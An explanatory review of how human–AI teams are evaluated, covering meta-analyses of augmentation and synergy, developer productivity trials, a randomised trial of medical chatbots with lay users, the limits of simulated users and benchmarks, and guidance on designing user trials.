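Good advice from an AI system corrects some of people's mistakes, but wrong advice introduces others. To find the net effect, researchers compare how well a person does with the AI to how well the person and the AI each do alone. *Augmentation* means the person does better with the AI than without it. *Synergy* means the two together do better than either does alone.

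Suppose a nurse sorting headache cases gets 70% right, an AI gets 85% right, and the nurse using the AI gets 80% right. Augmentation is +10 percentage points (80 − 70) and synergy is −5 (80 − 85). The nurse does better with the AI, but the AI alone would get more cases right.

### Putting studies on one scale

Some experiments measure accuracy, while others measure minutes or the quality of an essay. To pool them in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies, researchers convert each result into a standardised difference such as *Hedges' g*:

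*g* = correction × (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

Augmentation compares the person and AI together with the person alone, and synergy compares them with whichever of the two does better alone. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. If it is 20 points for the nurses, then 10 points of augmentation gives a *g* of about 0.5, and a synergy of −5 points gives about −0.25. Results from small samples tend to be too large, so the correction shrinks them, but with 20 people in each group it changes *g* by only 2%.

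By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average person with AI outscores about 69% of people without it. But *g* doesn't measure how many more patients get the right answer, because the same 10 points would give a *g* of 1 among nurses whose scores varied half as much.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

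The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
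| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may simply be that someone who is right more often has more chances to correct the AI and fewer chances to reject its right answers.

### The 2026 update

Most of those experiments were done before people began to work with chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ran a new meta-analysis of studies of generative AI. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier meta-analysis.

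| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The new synergy figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Their studies can show that AI helped people, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone.

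The estimate of synergy is lower than in 2024, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the team with the better of the measured human and AI scores also biases the estimate slightly against synergy, since the better score is sometimes higher only by chance. This bias can't explain much of the result, because it would lower *g* by only about 0.06 if 50 people and an AI were truly equal.

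AI agents did most of the work. They started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations until they had 15,495. GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra looked for the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers from them. The system repeats the search on a schedule and adds new studies.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full review and extraction. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of screening decisions and 83% of decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but the true share of papers with errors could still be as high as 10%.

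The main findings held up under the researchers' other checks. With outlying experiments removed, augmentation was 0.45 and synergy was −0.20. But augmentation was larger in smaller experiments, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems studied are probably well behind those of late 2026.

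### What goes with better results

The 2026 analysis also looked for features of experiments that went with better results:

- *Who is stronger alone*: augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger than the person.
- *Type of task*: the AI's lead was concentrated in decisions, where people choose from fixed options. When people created something, such as a text, the two were about equal alone.
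- *Division of labour*: augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.
- *Explanations*: augmentation was higher when the AI explained itself.

These are only associations, because the researchers compared different experiments. The experiments that divided the labour may also have used tasks that are easy to divide, or more skilled participants. The researchers examined each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some links could be due to chance.

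The first finding is also partly arithmetic, since a person has more room to improve when the AI is stronger. The finding on explanations doesn't show that they help people spot the AI's errors. Some experiments on overreliance found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, and this alone would raise scores when the AI is usually right.

Feedback may determine whether explanations help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Synergy was clearly negative when people had explanations but no feedback (*g* = −0.31). It was 0.30 when they had both, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This fits the evidence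 that people learn an AI's error boundary by seeing its mistakes. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those 10 studies may explain the difference.

### What synergy requires

If a person and an AI make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other. They have to err on different cases, and somebody has to be able to tell whom to follow when they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into exact conditions. Here is one way the nurse and the AI could have reached their scores of 70, 85 and 80 on 100 cases:

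| Nurse alone | AI alone | Nurse with AI | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

The nurse and the AI disagree on 35 cases. If the nurse always followed whichever was right, they would score 95 together. Two subtractions show what happens instead:

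gain over the nurse = nurse's errors corrected − nurse's right answers abandoned = 17 − 7 = +10

gain over the AI = AI's errors corrected − AI's right answers rejected = 3 − 8 = −5

Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy requires both differences to be positive, as long as the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. When the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, a positive second difference is enough, because a result better than the AI's is also better than the person's. Under the same assumption, the nurse must be right more than half the time when overruling the AI in order to beat it. The nurse overrules it 11 times and is right only 3 times.

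This is stricter than requiring that people generally rely on the AI appropriately. A doctor might accept most of the AI's right answers and reject most of its wrong ones, yet still do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right far more often than it is wrong, the doctor could still reject more right answers than wrong ones.

The researchers applied their conditions to seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then gave a final diagnosis. In three of them, clinicians with AI advice were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The largest gain was in reading spinal X-rays, where the doctors were right 79% of the time, the AI 78% and the doctors with the AI 88%. In the other four, the AI was more accurate alone, and the clinicians lost more accuracy by overruling it than they gained. Radiologists reading knee scans, for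 example, overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

In the four failures, clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and they mostly overruled it in the wrong cases. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues' own data, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Encouraging clinicians to challenge the AI more often could have made their results worse.

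### Confidence that separates right from wrong

An AI can help people decide when to overrule it by being less confident when it is wrong. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people in the US. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. After each answer, they saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their answer before learning which colour was right.

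The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five assistants. They set each assistant's accuracy and how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

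| Assistant's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When assistants were equally accurate, better separation led to better decisions and more synergy. The 55% assistant also helped people more than the first three did, although it was wrong more often. People who can see when an assistant is likely to be wrong can use their own answer instead.

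An assistant can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, without having good separation. For example, one that reports 66% confidence in every answer and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to reject.

The conditions were favourable, because people saw the right answer after every animation and could learn what the confidence scores meant, and because a separation of 0.99 is close to perfect. Even so, people with the best assistant scored 78%, when they could have scored about 84%, assuming their own answers were equally good on the questions the assistant got wrong. Confidence scores matter less as the person's own ability falls. Someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy affects the result.

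### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about whether they benefit from AI at all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI could be used on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

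The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

The developers recorded the times themselves, but each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, using models from early 2025. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The study measured augmentation in speed, not synergy, because it didn't test the AI alone on the tasks.

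METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 10 developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

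The true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR therefore believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

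Self-reported speedups are now much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be true, since people may use AI to build things, such as an extra dashboard, that would have taken days by hand but aren't worth much. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

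In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier rate. The staff figure describes how fast individuals work, while METR's describes the progress of the company as a whole.

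Researchers can compare two AI systems to avoid asking people to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Such a comparison measures progress between models well, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

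### Is synergy the right standard?

If only accuracy matters and an AI is more accurate alone than with a person, the person is making the results worse. This is harder to avoid when the AI is stronger. Suppose an AI is right on 97% of cases and a nurse on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the nurse will be right and the AI wrong on about 18, and the AI will be right and the nurse wrong on about 388. To do better than the AI alone, a nurse who catches half of the 18 errors can reject no more than 8 of the 388 right answers, and few people are likely to be that selective.

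Keeping a person involved also takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that checking the code became a bottleneck.

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that some mistakes matter far more than others. Suppose an AI alone makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, including 3 missed emergencies, while a nurse using it makes 50, including 1 missed emergency. Synergy in accuracy is −2 points. But if a missed emergency is as bad as 100 other mistakes, the AI's mistakes are equivalent to 327 ordinary ones and the nurse's to 149, so patients are better off with the nurse using the AI. A hospital would need many more than 1,000 cases to establish this, since a difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance.

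There are other reasons to keep a person involved that accuracy scores don't measure. The law may require human oversight, patients may want someone who can answer for a decision, and the AI may pursue something other than what patients want. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure in such cases. But a hospital that can't use the AI alone should still test it alone to learn how much the nurse improves or worsens the results.

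People may also need to keep their skills for when the AI fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In examinations without AI, they found a growth that can turn cancerous 28.4% of the time before AI became routine and 22.4% of the time after. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. If they did, approving the AI's findings all day would not prevent the loss, and they would need regular practice without AI.

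Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move from doing the task alongside the AI to defining it, checking results and overseeing the system. The evidence on division of labour gives this some support, and the hospital could try a simple version. Suppose the AI passes its 50 least confident cases in 1,000 to a specialist, and these include 15 of its 30 errors. If the specialist gets 40 of the 50 right, where the AI would have got 35, accuracy rises from 97% to 97.5%. This is a small synergy, and the specialist reads 50 cases instead of 1,000. The AI's other 15 errors would still reach patients unchecked, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious they are.

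If a hospital is free to use the AI alone, synergy is the right standard, provided that the score counts serious errors more heavily and includes the staff's time. If a nurse working with the AI gets worse results by that measure than the AI alone, the nurse should have a different job in the process, even if the nurse does better with the AI than without it.

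## Why do tests of the model alone fail to predict results with users?

A *model-only test*, such as a benchmark, examines an AI system's outputs without a user. Usually the case is already written up clearly, and nobody has to act on the answer. A patient with a headache has to decide what to type, make sense of the reply and choose what to do. A problem at any of these steps can keep the patient from getting or using a right answer. A *user trial* measures how well people do when they use the system, usually with random assignment.

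### The medical advice trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested models alone and with users on the same medical cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a bleed around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema.

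Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in these scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used search engines or went straight to sites such as the National Health Service's. Each person did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

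The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
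| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. The chatbot users' success rate was below 34.5%, so the control group's was no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, though with 600 responses per group the trial could have missed a benefit of about 5 percentage points.

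People did not seem to notice that the chatbot hadn't helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, so the hospital would have wrongly concluded from a satisfaction survey that the chatbot had helped.

### Where the right answers got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with users. This 26-point drop came before users had decided on an answer. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in the users' answers, so roughly half of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out.

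Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be.

The chatbots made mistakes too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. One recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, the sort of detail a doctor would have asked about.

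Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users had trouble picking it out. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Users listed 1.3 on average, and 39% of these were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed several had more chances than a user who listed one. Some users may also have wanted to know what to do and never asked what was wrong. The comparison on level of care is fairer, because models and users both had to choose one of five options. The models' performance alone was mediocre, with 56% of choices correct, compared with about 43% for people using them. For Llama 3, the gap could be due to chance.

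### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether either of two less expensive tests could have predicted these results. The first used 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while its users scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch is noise, since there were only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on brain bleeds, but noise wouldn't produce gaps that large so consistently in one direction.

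The second test replaced the participants with *simulated users*, AI models that play the part of human users. GPT-4o acted as a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, better than the real participants did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

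Simulated patients were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the level of care, and no better at naming a condition. These estimates come from ten scenarios per model and are imprecise, but they are clearly too low for simulated patients to replace real people in tests.

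### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were current in 2024 and are far behind the models of December 2026. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but that alone would barely have changed the trial's result. If a model named a relevant condition in 100% of cases instead of 95%, and its users' success rate rose in proportion, they would still name one only about 36% of the time. Models that ask better questions and give clearer advice could make a much bigger difference.

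Many tests of newer models also leave users out. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes *under-triaged*, meaning they recommended less urgent care than the case needed. These results don't establish how patients would do with GPT-5.5, because patients might leave out a symptom, or go to hospital even when the model recommended less urgent care.

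Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most tests start after the hardest step, which is turning a patient's first complaint into a problem that a clinician could work with. Real patients' first complaints are often vague or misleading, and they call the distance between such a complaint and a workable problem the *preformulation gap*. Doctors normally close it by asking questions. In a 1975 study that they cite, doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking with the patient, and it matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

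Their main example is someone who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In July 2026, ChatGPT (using GPT-5.5 Instant) replied with common symptoms of food poisoning, advice to sip fluids and eat bland food, and a list of warning signs. It asked about other illnesses only at the end. A patient who read that far might then mention diabetes and a missed insulin dose, which would suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. But someone too ill to finish reading might go to bed without mentioning either.

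Hua and colleagues wrote four such cases as scripts in which the patient reveals more with each message, and ran them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then repeated the runs, but told the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
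| Asked three or more questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a patient's unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for the patient to read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Chest pain was the exception, since all three models began with emergency warnings and questions even without the instruction. The problem therefore seems worst when the first message sounds harmless.

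The improvement in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction asked for most of the behaviours that the researchers then counted. The instruction also didn't reliably get models to ask for the fact that mattered. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication at the start. The study had no real patients, so it couldn't test whether the order of advice and questions changes what people do. Such an effect is plausible, given how many people in the medical advice trial left out information.

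### When the answer format changes the result

A model-only test can also give a misleading picture of the model itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The tool could not ask questions and had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now).

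In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They either kept the original wording or rewrote it in a patient's style with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two AI judges converted the written answers to letters.

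| Wording | Answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Written | 78.7% | 50% |

The emergency figures rest on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, and they vary with the format of the answer. For the less obvious ketoacidosis case, the models typically wrote that the patient should check their glucose and ketones, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no option for "today", so the judges scored this advice as C, which means within 24 to 48 hours and counted as a failure. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

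Asking a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers but chose the emergency letter only 4 times in 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 25 to 0, while two Claude models each scored 25 in both formats. The first version of the paper reported only this set of experiments and attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' ability. The current version makes the narrower claim that both format and ability matter, since a model may actually recommend something different when it has to pick a letter.

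Evaluators should therefore report results in more than one format. But neither format measures what a patient does after reading "be seen today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the written answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could do so. They recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted replies. That would test the model better, but evaluators would still need real people to find out whether anyone follows the advice.

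### How realistic are simulated users?

Developers like simulated users because they can run thousands of conversations with them overnight. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated users and real people were still scarce. The existing comparisons give discouraging results for simulated users.

*AutoSim* (2026) compared real and simulated users of a conversational search system. The simulated users wrote polite, complete requests averaging 37.5 words, while real people averaged 12.8. Given one message of each kind, a program trained to tell them apart identified which was which 88% of the time. Telling the model simulating the users to be terse and showing it real messages to imitate changed the length of its messages, but the program could still distinguish them from real ones about as easily. Closing the gap required changing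 the model's weights.

Tests of the headache chatbot need realistic messages, because a simulated patient who reports every symptom in full sentences removes the main difficulty that real patients had. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates an emergency triage tool and used GPT-5.2 for the tool, the simulated patient and the AI judge that scored the result. The study also had human raters, a useful check because when one model fills all three roles, the simulated patient may follow the tool's questions more easily than a real patient would, and the judge may score the tool's advice too highly.

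*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested a further assumption, that the score at the end of a simulated conversation reflects how good the service was. 451 people took the simulated user's place in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer requests. An agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state. Passing was only weakly related to how people rated the agent's work. For example, an agent can change a booking correctly and still leave the customer confused about what it did.

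Flaws in simulated users matter more when developers use them to train assistants as well as to test them. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), such training has consistently relied on language models role-playing as users. An assistant trained this way could learn to serve people who explain themselves perfectly.

### How to design a user trial

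A health service could use the 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) to test whether its headache chatbot helps people choose the right level of care. The recommendations come mostly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies, but most are established practice in those fields.

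**Comparison groups.** The service should randomly assign people to the chatbot or to their usual sources of help. It should also test the chatbot alone in two ways:

| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| People with their usual sources | Whether the chatbot helps at all |
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | How much gets lost between the chatbot and the user |
| Chatbot alone, given only what users typed | How much of that loss comes from missing information |

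The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI switched off. That is the right choice for a researcher who wants to separate the AI's effect from the interface's, but a health service deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares more about whether people do better with it than with a search engine.

Search engines now make this comparison harder. In 2024, few showed AI-written answers, so the control group in the medical advice trial mostly worked without AI. A control group in 2026 might use AI without meaning to. Researchers should record what people used but still analyse everyone in their assigned group, because the groups might no longer be alike if they removed the people who used AI.

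Participants in a user study should resemble the intended users. Researchers should measure their medical knowledge and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, because a chatbot may help newcomers and regular users differently. The scenarios should be new, so that the model can't have seen them in training, and should include irrelevant details, so that participants have to decide what to mention. They should also be hard enough that the control group doesn't get nearly everything right. Written scenarios can't reproduce pain or fear, so a good result should be followed by field testing.

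The researchers should choose one main outcome before they collect data, such as the share of people who choose the right level of care. They should count choices that are too cautious separately from choices that aren't cautious enough, since an unnecessary appointment is far less serious than a missed bleed.

**Preregistration** means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that nobody can switch unnoticed to an outcome that looks better. Researchers can still change the plan if they report the change. Bean and colleagues disclosed that they had to replace 98 participants when the models stopped responding, that they changed their rule for when to stop collecting data, and that they added the tests of the models without people after preregistering. The comparisons with exam questions and simulated patients are therefore more exploratory than the main result.

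**Sample size.** Suppose 44% of people choose the right level of care with their usual sources, and the service wants a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%. The trial needs about 390 people per group at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, or about 660 at the *p* < 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI. The guidelines also advise planning for about four times as many people to test whether the effect differs between, say, new and experienced users. Few trials will be that large, so most claims about who benefits from a chatbot will be tentative.

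Researchers should use a fixed version of the model and record its name, settings and dates of use. If the provider replaces the model partway through the study, the comparison with the control group is still fair as long as people were joining both groups throughout, but the result applies to a mixture of two chatbots. Running the same few scenarios through the model every day would show when it had changed. Hua and colleagues used OpenAI's "chat-latest", which refers to whichever model is current, so other researchers may not be able to repeat that part of their study.

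### Describing behaviour instead of testing a hypothesis

Some researchers think trials like this are the wrong way to answer certain questions. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. All ten attempted a routine three-day procedure while staff watched.

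The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for studies of this kind, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is hard to measure, and watching each person for days keeps the groups small. They recommend collecting detailed observations at each stage, and letting people attempt later stages even if they fail an earlier one. Such observations can reveal problems that a pass rate would not. When the researchers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

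This argument supports recording more than pass rates, but it is a weak reason to give up on comparisons. Without a control group, the health service might watch people have apparently useful conversations with its chatbot and never learn that a search engine would have served them as well or better. With five people in each group, it could easily mistake luck for a benefit. In the medical advice trial, random assignment showed that the chatbots weren't helping, and the transcripts suggested why. A study of only ten people should describe what they did and leave the size of the effect to a larger study.

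### Should AI benchmarks include people?

In the position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so testing AI without people pushes developers towards replacing workers instead of helping them. Tests with people could also directly measure whether a system is helpful or easy to understand. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, according to its *AI Centaur Benchmarks*.

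Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case and set out how it could work. They would keep model-only tests and add two more tiers:

1. Model-only benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, screen for basic ability.
2. Simulated users help developers improve how a system works with people.
3. Tests with real participants come before deployment, or when researchers need a baseline in a new field.

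They also propose three groups of measures. The last column applies them to the headache chatbot.

| Group | Examples | For the headache chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Team performance | Quality, time, consistency, new ideas | Share of people who choose the right level of care |
| Effects on the person | Learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control | Whether people later recognise a warning sign without help |
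| Quality of the collaboration | Turn-taking, shared understanding, recovery from mistakes | Whether the conversation recovers after the chatbot misreads a symptom |

How much each measure counts would depend on the work. Someone supervising an AI that makes the decisions needs to stay attentive and catch errors, while programming with an AI in the way two programmers work together depends more on smooth turn-taking. For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real software problems to compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Participants would also solve problems without help before and after, to show whether they had learned anything.

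The claim that benchmarks push AI towards replacing people is plausible, but neither proposal tests it, and companies also have commercial reasons to automate work. Scoring people and AI together wouldn't necessarily change that, because a developer can raise the joint score by improving the AI and ignoring the person. Comparing the joint score with the AI-alone condition would show whether the person adds anything, and in pooled experiments the person often made the results worse. The measures of learning and control would also help, if developers can't drop them when the main score looks good.

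### Cost, speed and stand-ins

Testing with people can be cheap for a company that offers medical advice to millions, though cost is the usual objection to it. The 1,298 people in the medical advice trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors, software and researchers' time will have cost far more, but much of that work can be reused for the next model. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing each new model with engineers on a set of around 50 tasks would cost about $10,000. Cost is a stronger objection to trials that need scarce specialists or weeks of work per person, which are much more expensive.

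Speed is a more serious problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, but the paper came out nearly 16 months later, when the models were already old. A developer with scenarios and recruitment ready could finish a trial of this size in two months, before release, and publish the results with the model. It couldn't do this for every minor update, but it could rerun the model-only tests each time and repeat the user trial when the model starts to behave differently in conversation, for example by asking fewer questions.

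Kulveit and colleagues want more investment in simulated users, which seem to solve both problems, but only for early screening. They acknowledge that today's simulated users underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and emotions. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with warning signs of a brain bleed to lie down, the developer should fix it without waiting for a trial. But a chatbot that does well with simulated patients may still fail with real ones, as all three chatbots did in 2024.

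Better simulations of users may make these tests more predictive. *AutoSim* closed the gap, which suggests that the problem is solvable, at least for search, but someone has to check each simulation against real people in the setting where it will be used. A developer could run 40 scenarios with both real and simulated patients, adjust the simulation on 20 of them, and test whether it predicts which of the remaining scenarios real patients get wrong. If it does, the developer could use the simulation between trials and repeat the check whenever the chatbot or its users change.

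## How should an AI system be assessed once it is part of an organisation?

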